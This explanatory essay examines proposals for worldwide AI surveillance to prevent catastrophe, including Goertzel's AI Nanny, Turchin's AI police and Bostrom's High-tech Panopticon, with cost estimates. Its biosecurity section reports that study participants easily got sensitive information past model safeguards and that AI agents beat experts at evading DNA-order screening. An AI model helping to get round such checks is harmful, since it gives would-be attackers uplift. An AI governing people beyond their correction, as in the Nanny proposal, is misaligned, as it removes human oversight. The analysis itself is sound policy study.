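# Global surveillance by narrow AI systems and the risk of entrenched control

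## What is being proposed, and by whom?

Global surveillance by narrow AI is an idea from the literature on catastrophic risk, the study of events that could devastate or end human civilisation. It responds to the fear that some future technology, perhaps an engineered virus or an uncontrollable AI, will allow a few people to do irreparable harm. To prevent this, computer systems would monitor everyone on Earth and alert an authority able to stop those preparing mass destruction or forbidden AI research. The idea developed in the work of Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur; Alexey Turchin, a writer on existential risk; and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They propose somewhat different versions and differ in how far they would defend them.

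A narrow AI system is built for a limited range of tasks and lacks general problem-solving ability. For example, software that matches faces in a crowd against a police database may do that job better than any officer, but it can't do unrelated tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would handle the full range of problems that people can. Superintelligence, which remains hypothetical, would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. The usual example is a machine that repeatedly redesigns itself, getting better at redesign each time, until no group of humans can keep up.

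Surveillance is the systematic watching of people to influence or control what they do, as with the ankle tags that some countries use instead of prison. Preventive policing adds interception, in which officers stop a person preparing a destructive act before he carries it out, for instance by arresting a bomb-maker who has bought the chemicals but not yet mixed them.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world. A state might have one if it could find and disable all its rivals' nuclear weapons at once. Entrenchment, or lock-in, means that nobody can remove or reform a regime in the ways that ended earlier ones. East Germany had one of the most thorough secret police forces in history, and its government still fell in 1989. A world government with equally thorough police might never fall if it had no foreign rivals and watched every citizen.

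### Three versions of the idea

The oldest version, Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), does not rely on narrow AI. Goertzel was worried about the Singularity, the hypothetical moment at which machines far cleverer than people take over the direction of technological change. He thought that nobody could halt technology, that it was putting more destructive power within reach of people with less money and skill, and that human regulators were too slow to keep watch over it. His example was a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists in league with terrorists. Some of his colleagues hoped to build a vastly superhuman AI with reliably friendly goals, but he thought nobody had any idea how, so he suggested an AI nanny as a stopgap.

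The AI Nanny, as he called it, would be an AGI somewhat more intelligent than humans, perhaps as far above people as people are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide, control a large force of robots, and be connected to building controls, robot factories and self-driving cars. Its designers would set its goals in advance and strongly inhibit it from changing them, from rapidly raising its own intelligence, and from doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It would have a mandate to prevent technologies that threatened its other goals, and would also work to abolish disease and scarcity. It would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he admitted was somewhat arbitrary.

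Goertzel returned to the subject in a 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, in which the machine either delays the Singularity until people understand it better or prevents it forever. The second possibility fits oddly with his earlier essay, which assumed that permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable.

Goertzel thought an AI Nanny could be installed either by one party acting without anyone else's consent or by the most powerful governments cooperating more closely than they do now. He favoured an open, international and democratic process, partly because it would make it harder for the developers to give themselves a secret override. Once running, though, the machine would govern largely by itself. He answered only "Oops" when an imagined critic asked what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw just after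 the launch, when nobody could undo it.

The objection that did most to shape later versions came from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two researchers on AI risk. As LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality and AI, summarises it, they held that programming a safe AI Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly AI. If so, the stopgap depends on the same work it was meant to allow time for. Goertzel's essay contains a partial answer, which is that the Nanny would not radically modify itself, and keeping goals stable through radical self-modification is the hardest part of the friendly AI problem. That removes one difficulty, but people would still be trying to correct a machine that may be as far above them in intelligence as they are above apes.

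In *Narrow AI Nanny* (2018), Turchin argued that only powerful AI could guard the whole world against engineered pandemics and rogue AI projects. This seemed to require AGI, which he thought must not be built because nobody knows how to make it safe. He therefore proposed a narrow AI system with little intelligence of its own, which would draw its power from huge quantities of data and the resources of the organisation behind it. He pointed to products already in use. Palantir's software searches large databases for hidden connections between people, and New Orleans had used it to identify potential criminals from their activity on social networks. The Chinese company SenseTime held data describing hundreds of millions of faces.

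Turchin called the worldwide version "AI police". Its main job would be to prevent dangerous AI research anywhere in the world, so its obvious targets would be AI researchers and companies, and he wanted monitoring tools in every research centre capable of such work. Elsewhere in the same text, he extends its remit to terrorists, biological risks and nuclear weapons. He wrote that the system would do what intelligence agencies already do, but without blind spots. That would seem to require watching almost everyone, even if the system were looking for only a few people.

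He thought the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower was most likely to build the system, and named the US National Security Agency and the Chinese government as the most probable candidates. In his plan, the superpower first gains a decisive advantage and uses it to take over the world, and only then sets up the AI police.

Bostrom also considered surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), but he treated AI as one of several technologies that might prove dangerous, no more central than biotechnology. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless policing and global governance become far stronger. In connection with surveillance, he worries most about the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Punishment does not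 deter them, so someone has to catch them while they are still preparing.

To show what this might take, Bostrom sketched a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison in which a guard could see any inmate at any time. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Bostrom explains in a note that the tag's Orwellian name is deliberate. Algorithms classify what the wearer is doing and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who may ask for an explanation or send a drone or a police unit. The software is narrow AI by the definition above, because it sorts and forwards information and a person decides what to do. In this scheme, states police their own populations, and some form of global governance is strong enough to compel any state that refuses. Bostrom leaves that form open, and either a dominant superpower or a multilateral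 institution would satisfy his hypothesis.

| Proposal | Whom it watches | What it would prevent | The AI | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | Everyone, online and in the physical world | A premature Singularity; destructive use of advanced technologies | An AGI somewhat above human level | Largely the machine itself, for up to 200 years, after governments or a single party install it |
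| Turchin's AI police | AI researchers and companies first, then other potentially dangerous people | Unauthorised AI research; biological and nuclear risks | Narrow AI with very large stores of data | Probably the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower |
| Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon | Everyone, through a wearable device | Mass destruction by individuals or small groups | Algorithms that classify video and sound for human officers | States, under strong global governance |

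### How far the authors endorse it

The press has taken Bostrom for an advocate more readily than anyone else. After he spoke at the TED conference in April 2019, the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell ran an article titled *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, which opened by reporting that he had made a case for mass government surveillance. The same article included his correction that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but describes what a general capacity to survive such a technology would require. He added that the downsides were huge.

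The paper supports what he says. Bostrom does not judge the overall balance of arguments. He claims to have found a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He says little about the case against surveillance because he thinks people already know it well, and he warns readers not to take his brevity for a low opinion of it. Still, he calls the protection these capacities would offer "a considerable reason" for building them, and he says they may be the only general defence. For a reader who already believes the hypothesis, the paper is therefore more than a neutral classification.

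Turchin's disclaimer is blunter and harder to reconcile with the rest of his text. He writes that the plan is "not what we recommend", only the most logical course for a hypothetical rational agent, and that carrying it out could be dangerous and immoral because it amounts to starting a war against the whole world. He would much prefer that all countries set up a United Nations committee for the prevention of global risks, but he considers this unlikely for now and adds that such a committee would still need AI police. So his moral objection is mainly to the conquest and much less to the surveillance. Without quite recommending the plan or warning against it, he concludes that it could be the only chance of stopping a hostile superintelligence, whatever the risks.

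Goertzel came closest of the three to arguing for his proposal. He concluded that trying to build an AI Nanny was probably a good idea, though he said the idea of one irritated him as a lover of freedom and denied that he was issuing a call to arms. He conceded that the AI Nanny was odious, but compared it with government, which he finds both odious and necessary.

In a more recent podcast debate, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira asked Goertzel about an imaginary dial that would halve the time to every research breakthrough. Goertzel said he would turn it up because he expects groups like his own to reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government do. He wants development to be decentralised, and he fears a period in which rival heads of state each control an early AGI. He thought a benevolent, democratic world government that sets the pace of AI for the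 common good was a pleasant subject for science fiction, but he saw no sign of geopolitics moving that way. In 2011 he had expected the necessary cooperation to become a lot easier once leaders understood the risks. His remarks don't retract the AI Nanny proposal, since the question was about the pace of research, but they do suggest that he has lost faith in the more consensual of his two routes to it.

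### Other ways of preventing dangerous AI

Most work on AI safety tries to make a particular system behave well. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, call such measures local, because they do nothing about a careless laboratory elsewhere. A global solution ensures that no AI anywhere on Earth is dangerous, and they sort the candidates into four groups:

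- No AI: governments ban the technology or otherwise prevent it, for example by closing the world's chip factories, of which the paper counts around 200.
- One AI: the first sufficiently powerful system prevents the creation of any others.
- Many AIs: a network of systems keeps a balance and can jointly restrain a rogue member.
- Humans inside AI: people augment themselves with the technology or become part of it, so that no separate machine stands against them.

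Surveillance does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Turchin and colleagues list it under "One AI", as a joint project of many parties, alongside an international research centre modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. But they also describe four levels of AI Nanny, and the lowest is a way to enforce "No AI". It is a distributed surveillance system with little intelligence that upholds a universal ban on self-improving AI. The second level is a data-driven AI built by a large international project, and the third is a net of narrow AIs (the AI police). The fourth is Goertzel's superhuman version, which they think would be as hard to control as any other strong AI. Their abstract also uses "AI police" for the network of many AIs, where the systems restrain one another and do not necessarily watch people.

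The same paper lists ways to make a race between AI developers less dangerous, including no longer suggesting draconian surveillance. This advice draws on the risk researcher Seth Baum's reasoning that such suggestions make the effort to build beneficial AI look like the problem. On this view, proposing surveillance can do harm even if no one builds it.

The larger dispute is partly about whether such surveillance is needed. Bostrom says the strength of his reason for it is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and someone who accepts the hypothesis may still think that closer control of laboratories and materials would be enough for the most likely dangers. People also disagree about whether it would work. Narrow AI might not recognise rare and unfamiliar preparations for an attack among the daily activities of billions of people, and Turchin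 feared that a centralised system would have a blind spot at its own centre. They also disagree about how it would affect the distribution of power. Software that can find anyone preparing an attack could also find anyone organising a strike or an opposition party, and an organisation that ran it worldwide would have few outsiders left to restrain it.

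## Why might preventing catastrophe require watching everyone?

The argument for universal surveillance starts with Bostrom's comparison of human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (harmful, or a mixed blessing). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy, and nobody could put a black ball back after drawing it.

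### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main example is nuclear history with one fact changed. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Later research showed that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough.

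Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret further. The government might close every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would wonder what was so dangerous, and some would work it out. If 1,000 people know a secret and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that it stays secret is about 1 in 23,000. Even if the secret held, foreign scientists could make the discovery themselves. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments might confiscate glass and batteries after the first few cities were destroyed, and enforce the ban with informers, police raids on homes and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic scenario, societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

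The thought experiment shows only that human foresight had little to do with our escaping this danger, not that any such technology exists. Nuclear bombs are hard to build because nobody knows an easy way to make the nuclear material, and governments control the stocks that exist. Energy is not the obstacle. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calculates that electricity with the same energy as a one-kilotonne explosion would cost around $50,000.

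### The exact claim

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, it states that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's name for the present world order, and he gives it three features:

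- Limited preventive policing: states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- Limited global governance: no reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motivations: many people and governments act largely from self-interest, and a few actors belong to the apocalyptic residual.

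"Devastation" means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. World GDP fell by 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to identify harm bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. Someone could therefore accept the hypothesis and still think human extinction is unlikely.

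The argument that follows depends heavily on this definition. As Nielsen remarks, its first two features describe a civilisation by what it lacks. If weak policing and weak global governance are part of what makes the world vulnerable, then stronger policing and governance are bound to be among the remedies. The definition doesn't settle whether there are others.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

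Bostrom distinguishes several ways in which a black ball could do its damage:

- Type-1: a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Easy nukes are the standard case.
- Type-2a: powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. His example is a Cold War in which whichever side struck first could destroy the other's nuclear arsenal and survive.
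- Type-2b: a great many actors each gain from doing something slightly damaging, and the total is devastating. He imagines a climate so sensitive that emissions raise temperatures by 15 or 20 degrees.
- Type-0: a technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning people set off the disaster by accident. A physics experiment might turn the planet into an exotic form of matter.

A Type-1 vulnerability depends on both how much destruction a technology makes possible and how easy that destruction is to cause. If five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear device in a year, terrorism would get much worse but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

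Surveillance of individuals is an answer to Type-1 vulnerabilities, where the danger comes from people whom nobody can identify in advance and the authorities have to reach them before they finish. It helps much less against other vulnerabilities. Emissions build up slowly, so a state can punish polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter much if a few escape punishment. In a Type-0 case, the people watching would see responsible scientists doing approved work, so they would have no reason to intervene.

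The argument for surveillance fits dangers that come from states least well. A government that controls everything inside its borders may still have reason to strike first. Bostrom adds that stronger social control may have made past wars worse, because the bloodiest relied on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Better surveillance might help countries verify arms treaties, but he finds it equally plausible that the overall effect would be harmful. He also describes a special case in which rulers kill much of their own population because an AI police force can suppress any revolt and robots can replace the workers.

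The race to build superintelligent AI belongs at least partly in this category. In a note, Bostrom describes a leading developer who must either launch its system before it is safe or lose its lead to someone less careful. Watching hobbyists would not stop that developer, and a government that wanted its own laboratory to win might not use its surveillance to stop it either.

### Why the other remedies fall short

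Even for Type-1 vulnerabilities, surveillance is only one possible response. Bostrom arrives at it by ruling out the others, so his conclusion depends on how sound his reasons for rejecting them are.

He thinks a general halt to technological development is unrealistic because it would mean stopping inventive activity almost everywhere, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour slowing some fields and speeding up others, which he calls differential technological development. For instance, it would be bad to pursue cheaper laser enrichment of uranium but good to improve the monitoring of disease outbreaks. This approach delays the danger but doesn't solve the problem if attack stays easier than defence however far technology advances.

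Secrecy fails for the reasons Szilard's story illustrates. Restricting materials works well against a danger that requires something like uranium, but badly against one that requires only something like glass, and a future danger could resemble either. Deterrence fails because some people would go ahead even if they were certain to get caught. Extra caution by one laboratory achieves little if careless ones come after it.

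Bostrom thinks that changing enough people's motives to halve the apocalyptic residual, the group of would-be destroyers, would more plausibly cut the Type-1 risk by 5 or 10 per cent than by half, because nobody knows how many such people a new technology would require to cause a catastrophe. It might take one person with a pathogen or several hundred with a bomb each. He therefore spreads the probability roughly evenly over orders of magnitude, so that a requirement of 1 to 10 people is about as likely as one of 100 to 1,000.

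By a rough calculation, halving the residual would cut the risk by about 8 per cent, which is within his range. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, and one in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. Starting at 1, it takes about 13 doublings to reach 8,000. He assumes the number required is equally likely to lie in any of those doublings, so cutting the residual to 4,000 people removes only one of the 13 cases in which devastation follows. Halving the risk would require shrinking the residual from 8,000 people to about 90.

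Bostrom allows one exception, for a dangerous technique that at first requires rare skills and equipment. He thinks it could take several years before an average person could master such a technique, and until then, closer screening of people who apply to work in certain laboratories could noticeably reduce the risk.

That leaves preventive policing, which would have to cover everyone under the assumptions of the hardest case. One person may be able to cause the catastrophe, so the police would need to catch every plotter. The ingredients are everywhere, so inspectors couldn't intercept them at a factory or border post. The police don't know who the plotters are, so a list of suspects would miss some of them. Finally, a pathogen released in one country can kill people in all the others, so a single state that declines to watch its citizens leaves everyone exposed. This is why Bostrom pairs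 surveillance with global governance. He writes that a state which refused out of respect for privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters terrorists, even if it functioned well otherwise.

If any of these assumptions is false for a particular danger, the case for watching everyone weakens. Even if the alternatives fail, surveillance might not work either. Bostrom says its feasibility depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from things people should be free to do.

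### Why build it before the danger appears?

Bostrom doubts that the world would act in time if it waited until a black ball was in sight. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat, and humanity spent well over ten trillion dollars on the weapons. Yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. But he acknowledges that the Montreal Protocol dealt successfully with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

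His second reason is that a worldwide system of monitoring and response would take many years to build, even after winning political support, while the warning might be very short. He imagines a biology laboratory publishing a result and a blogger explaining a week later how anybody could use it to cause mass destruction. In a bad case, there might be only hours or days to act. He therefore suggests that states could in theory develop the capacity in advance without using it fully, though he admits that having a system on standby could make oppression more likely. He also thinks a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic.

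The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it makes the decision depend almost entirely on how likely one thinks a black ball is. If the danger may arrive without warning, the absence of warning signs is no reason to hold off. Keeping the system on standby is also less moderate than it sounds, because a system that had to start within hours would need its sensors in place and its staff trained beforehand. It would differ from a running system mainly in how much its operators chose to look at.

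### Is there a black ball?

Nobody can answer this by experiment. Inventing something cheap that wiped us out would refute the optimistic view, but nobody would survive to use the result. Nielsen points out that the hypothesis also covers all possible future technologies and their combinations. For example, fire is far less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes than in one without.

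Nielsen proposes a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition continues. He deliberately makes it a rough opposite of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis rather than its exact negation, and he sees a continuum of positions between the two. Both could be true, because a technology that was bound to kill a fifth of humanity yet could never kill the rest would meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation but not Nielsen's.

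For most of his life Nielsen took the friendly view for granted, and he thinks many technologists still do. He now takes seriously the possibility of "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions for catastrophe. One of his examples is a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium, each grain thinly coated with oxide. Fire would be unknown there, and the idea would seem absurd. Yet a little oxygen and a strong spark might start a fire that spread across the surface. He has made only basic checks of the chemistry. The example illustrates how a world can be vulnerable in ways its inhabitants can't see until they understand it better.

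Nielsen argues that the lack of a disaster so far doesn't show that such recipes are hard to find, because chance explores only a tiny fraction of the ways in which matter can be arranged, while a person with a good theory can go straight to the dangerous ones. The safe record is also weak statistical evidence. If people have made a very large number of inventions, *n*, without disaster, that record is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a risk of up to about 3/*n* per invention. At that rate, there would be a 95 per cent chance of at least one disaster in the next *n* inventions. A safe past shows that black balls are rare among inventions, but it is little evidence about whether one lies ahead now that people are inventing faster than ever.

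A better objection is that black balls exist but may have antidotes. Cheap vaccines, rapid testing and good protective equipment could turn a lethal pathogen into a manageable one. Whether a technology is a black ball would then depend on what people had invented before it. On this view, rapid and open research might be safer than restraint, because it brings the antidotes sooner. If an antidote would arrive ten years after the danger, doubling the pace of all research would shorten the period of exposure to five years.

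This objection works if most dangers have an antidote and civilisation can survive until it arrives. The first condition is as unproven as the existence of a black ball, and after eighty years there is still no reliable defence against a large nuclear attack. The second fails if a single release of a pathogen could destroy civilisation, since five years would give an attacker ample time. Faster research also brings forward any danger that has no antidote. Still, the objection weakens the argument by elimination. Bostrom says that a vulnerability can close when protective technology arrives, so surveillance might have to last only until then. In biology, spending on vaccines and air filtration protects people without monitoring what they do at home.

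### How many people would do it?

Bostrom thinks that for almost any terrible act, a small fraction of people would choose to commit it, whether from hatred, delusion or curiosity, or for revenge or extortion, and that fraction is a lot of people in a population of billions. He mentions al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. He also cites hackers who paralyse city services for money, although he concedes that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon.

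These cases show that such people exist, but they don't support a figure like one in a million. Many terrorists want something short of the end of the world, so bargaining or deterrence may work on them. More important, a dangerous person has to be both willing and able. If one person in a million is willing and one in 10,000 of those is able, the expected number of dangerous people on Earth is slightly below one. If one in a hundred is able, it is 80. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a fairly small change in what ordinary people can do may matter more than a large change in what they want. People bent on destruction may also be less patient and less competent than average, which would lower the total.

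The easy nukes scenario avoids this difficulty by assuming that almost everyone is able to cause mass destruction. That assumption is legitimate in a thought experiment about what would follow if such a technology existed, but it isn't evidence of how close we are to having one.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković accepts much of the framework but objects to treating the residual as a fixed quantity. He suggests that totalitarianism produces many of the residual's members. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković concludes that opposing totalitarian movements, and deradicalising people they have damaged, would shrink the residual. He also warns of a vicious circle in which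 creeping surveillance radicalises more people and so increases the danger it was meant to remove.

A novel can suggest a mechanism but can't show how common it is, and Ćirković calls for more research. The calculation above is also a problem for his proposal, because even a large cut in the residual barely reduces the risk. His partial answer is that an attack probably requires a minimum number of people working together. If every realistic technology needed at least 1,000 willing users, halving a residual of 8,000 would cut the risk by a third instead of a thirteenth. The vicious circle matters most if the surveillance is mediocre. A system that caught 99 per cent of plotters would still leave fewer of them uncaught unless it multiplied their number a hundredfold, but one that caught half would achieve nothing if it doubled their number.

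His other proposal is to map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can identify those that could cause catastrophe and avoid developing them. He argues that experts can chart how technologies depend on one another. This might make it possible to restrict a few lines of research instead of watching everyone. But an accurate map would be dangerous because it would show the easiest routes to mass destruction, and whoever made it would face Szilard's problem of whom to tell.

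### Does AI put mass harm within one person's reach?

AI could give more people the ability to do great harm, even if the number willing to do it stays the same. Researchers have tested this in biology, where large language models, the technology behind chatbots, might supply the expertise that amateurs lack.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of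 three tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet-only group.

The trial found no significant benefit on its main measure, but it had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real benefit. The confidence interval runs from a fall of about three-quarters in the success rate to a rise of 2.6 times. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the event, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval still included no effect. People with AI got further through the work, leading at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. However, the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

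The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within two months. It can't establish what a determined group could do in two years, or what later models can do. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a supply of materials, so in that respect their work was easier than an attacker's would be. The tasks only modelled parts of the process, so even the people who completed them had not shown that they could make a weapon.

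The results are very different for work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The study had only 57 participants and involved no laboratory work.

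Together, the two studies suggest that AI in 2025 could give people much of the knowledge they lacked but little of the practical skill. Lack of skill may not remain a barrier. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert on tasks in DNA design and laboratory automation, and on evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. It also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. If so, trials with beginners could understate the danger from the people most likely to succeed.

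AI developers run their own tests and tighten safeguards when a model appears too helpful. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials found that its 2025 models gave novices notable help with acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to place Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level. They add that earlier studies of this kind had extremely small samples, such as eight to ten people. The decision shows that Anthropic, which had access to its own unreleased results, considered the risk serious enough to justify precautions. But a safety level determines which protections a model receives and does not estimate how many people could carry out an attack, which is the number a Type-1 vulnerability depends on.

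## What would the system have to do, and could narrow AI do it?

To stop a plotter before he acts, a surveillance system has to detect signs of what people are doing, identify them, judge whether the activity is dangerous, refer doubtful cases to a person, and get somebody to the scene in time. A failure at any of these five steps could leave the plotter free to act. If each step worked 99 per cent of the time and failures were independent, the system would still fail to stop about one plotter in 20.

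In 2019 Bostrom thought it plausible that a state could stabilise a considerable share of Type-1 vulnerabilities by making full use of existing technology. He offered no test of this, and he noted that the details of his High-tech Panopticon were only illustrative. But he described how the system would work more fully than Goertzel or Turchin did, so his sketch is the most useful for seeing which steps are hard.

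### From the sensor to the police

Sensing is the step closest to what already exists. The freedom tag around each person's neck continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. Bostrom presents it as a slight advance on police body cameras, the trackers some parents use for their children, and mobile phones. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them well enough, which in his scheme includes most indoor spaces and vehicles. Unless the world also built a second network of fixed sensors, in homes as well as offices, people would have to sleep and wash with the tag on.

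Encryption would not prevent this surveillance, because the cameras would record what people typed and what appeared on their screens. But they would not capture what a program did while running unattended in a data centre, which is a serious gap if the aim is to prevent AI research.

Each tag is meant to identify one person, but people could swap tags or leave them with a friend. Bostrom doesn't discuss such tricks. Matching faces and voices would expose many of them. Someone who went out without a tag would still appear on the cameras of everyone they passed, though in a remote place they might pass nobody. In Bostrom's version, the system can also hide faces and name tags from the staff until an investigation needs them, so that officers judge an activity before they know whose it is.

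The software then classifies the wearer's activity from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues in the surroundings. The later steps depend on this one, because no workforce could watch 8.2 billion feeds. The software has to dismiss almost all human activity as harmless without missing the few minutes that matter.

When the software finds something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex that operates day and night. An officer there watches the video, listens to the audio and decides whether to question the wearer or send someone to investigate. Arrests and other penalties are for the small fraction of people who carry on after repeated warnings.

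This gradual approach suits a plot that takes weeks to prepare, such as one that requires assembling a laboratory, but not a person who already has a finished pathogen and can release it during the first warning. The software would therefore have to recognise the danger early in the preparations, when they look most like ordinary work.

Turchin's description of AI police involves a similar chain of steps but leaves out several details. After banning superintelligent AI, the authorities would have to identify every researcher and centre that might be capable of building it. The system would then look for indirect signs of dangerous activity. Turchin does not specify what the monitoring tools in those centres would record, who would review the results, or how quickly anyone would respond.

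Monitoring known research centres is a much smaller job than monitoring humanity, but Turchin also wants no blind spots. A group that wanted to avoid inspection would work somewhere that wasn't on the list. To keep the list complete, the authorities would have to search for unlisted laboratories among all the places with enough computers, and for unlisted researchers among all the people with enough skill, so monitoring the research centres would work only alongside much wider surveillance.

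### What would it cost?

Bostrom says that if the cost of the Panopticon fell to around US$140 per person per year, the world could monitor everyone continuously for less than 1 per cent of its GDP. For 8.2 billion people, that comes to about $1.15 trillion a year. He doesn't estimate what the system would actually cost.

According to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), world output this year will be about $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates, so the system would cost 0.91 per cent of it. At purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in poorer countries, world output is $222.8 trillion and the share falls to 0.52 per cent. The claim therefore holds today on both measures. When Bostrom published it in 2019, it held only at purchasing-power parity. The world then had about 7.7 billion people and an output of $88.5 trillion at market rates, so the system would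 have cost 1.2 per cent of output at market rates and just under 0.8 per cent at purchasing-power parity.

Market exchange rates are the better guide to the cost of cameras and chips, which sell for similar prices everywhere, while purchasing-power parity is better for wages, which vary between countries. Either way, a world average hides the burden on poor countries. In a country with an output of $1,000 per person, $140 a head would be 14 per cent of the economy. Richer countries would probably have to pay for the surveillance of poorer ones or accept large gaps in coverage.

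It is also unclear whether $140 would be enough. That is 38 cents a day, or 1.6 cents per hour of video, to cover the tag, the fixed sensors, the data connection, the analysis, the storage and the police. If each tag sent one megabit per second, a modest rate for several cameras, it would produce about four terabytes a year. The operators could save money by deleting most footage soon after the software checked it, but then they couldn't search old recordings when somebody discovered a new danger.

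Bostrom suggests that at $140 the system would plausibly pay for itself even if it prevented no catastrophe, because it could nearly eliminate many forms of crime and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. He gives no figure for the savings. To achieve them, the authorities would have to use the system against burglary and assault as well as mass destruction, and officers would have far more alarms to review.

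### How many officers would it need?

The number of alarms determines how many staff the system needs. The inputs below are invented, because nobody has run such a system, but they show how the workload grows.

If the software referred each person to an officer once every 100 days, there would be 82 million reviews a day. At five minutes each, they would occupy about 850,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. If each officer worked 220 days a year, the stations would need to employ about 1.4 million. At an average cost of $20,000 each, the officers would cost $28 billion a year, a small part of the $1.15 trillion. Only the referral rate changes in the table.

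| One review per person every | Reviews per day | Officers on duty each day | Annual staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 8.2 million | 85,000 | $2.8 billion |
| 100 days | 82 million | 850,000 | $28 billion |
| 10 days | 820 million | 8.5 million | $280 billion |
| Day | 8.2 billion | 85 million | $2.8 trillion |

If officers reviewed each person once a day, their cost alone would be more than twice the whole budget. One review every 100 days would be affordable, but the software could then flag only five minutes of a person's roughly 1,600 waking hours. It would have to avoid flagging cooking, home repairs, school chemistry and amateur electronics.

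If one review in 100 sent two officers to the scene for two hours, the 820,000 visits a day would require about 410,000 more officers on duty. Bostrom also wants both software and people to monitor the officers for abuse.

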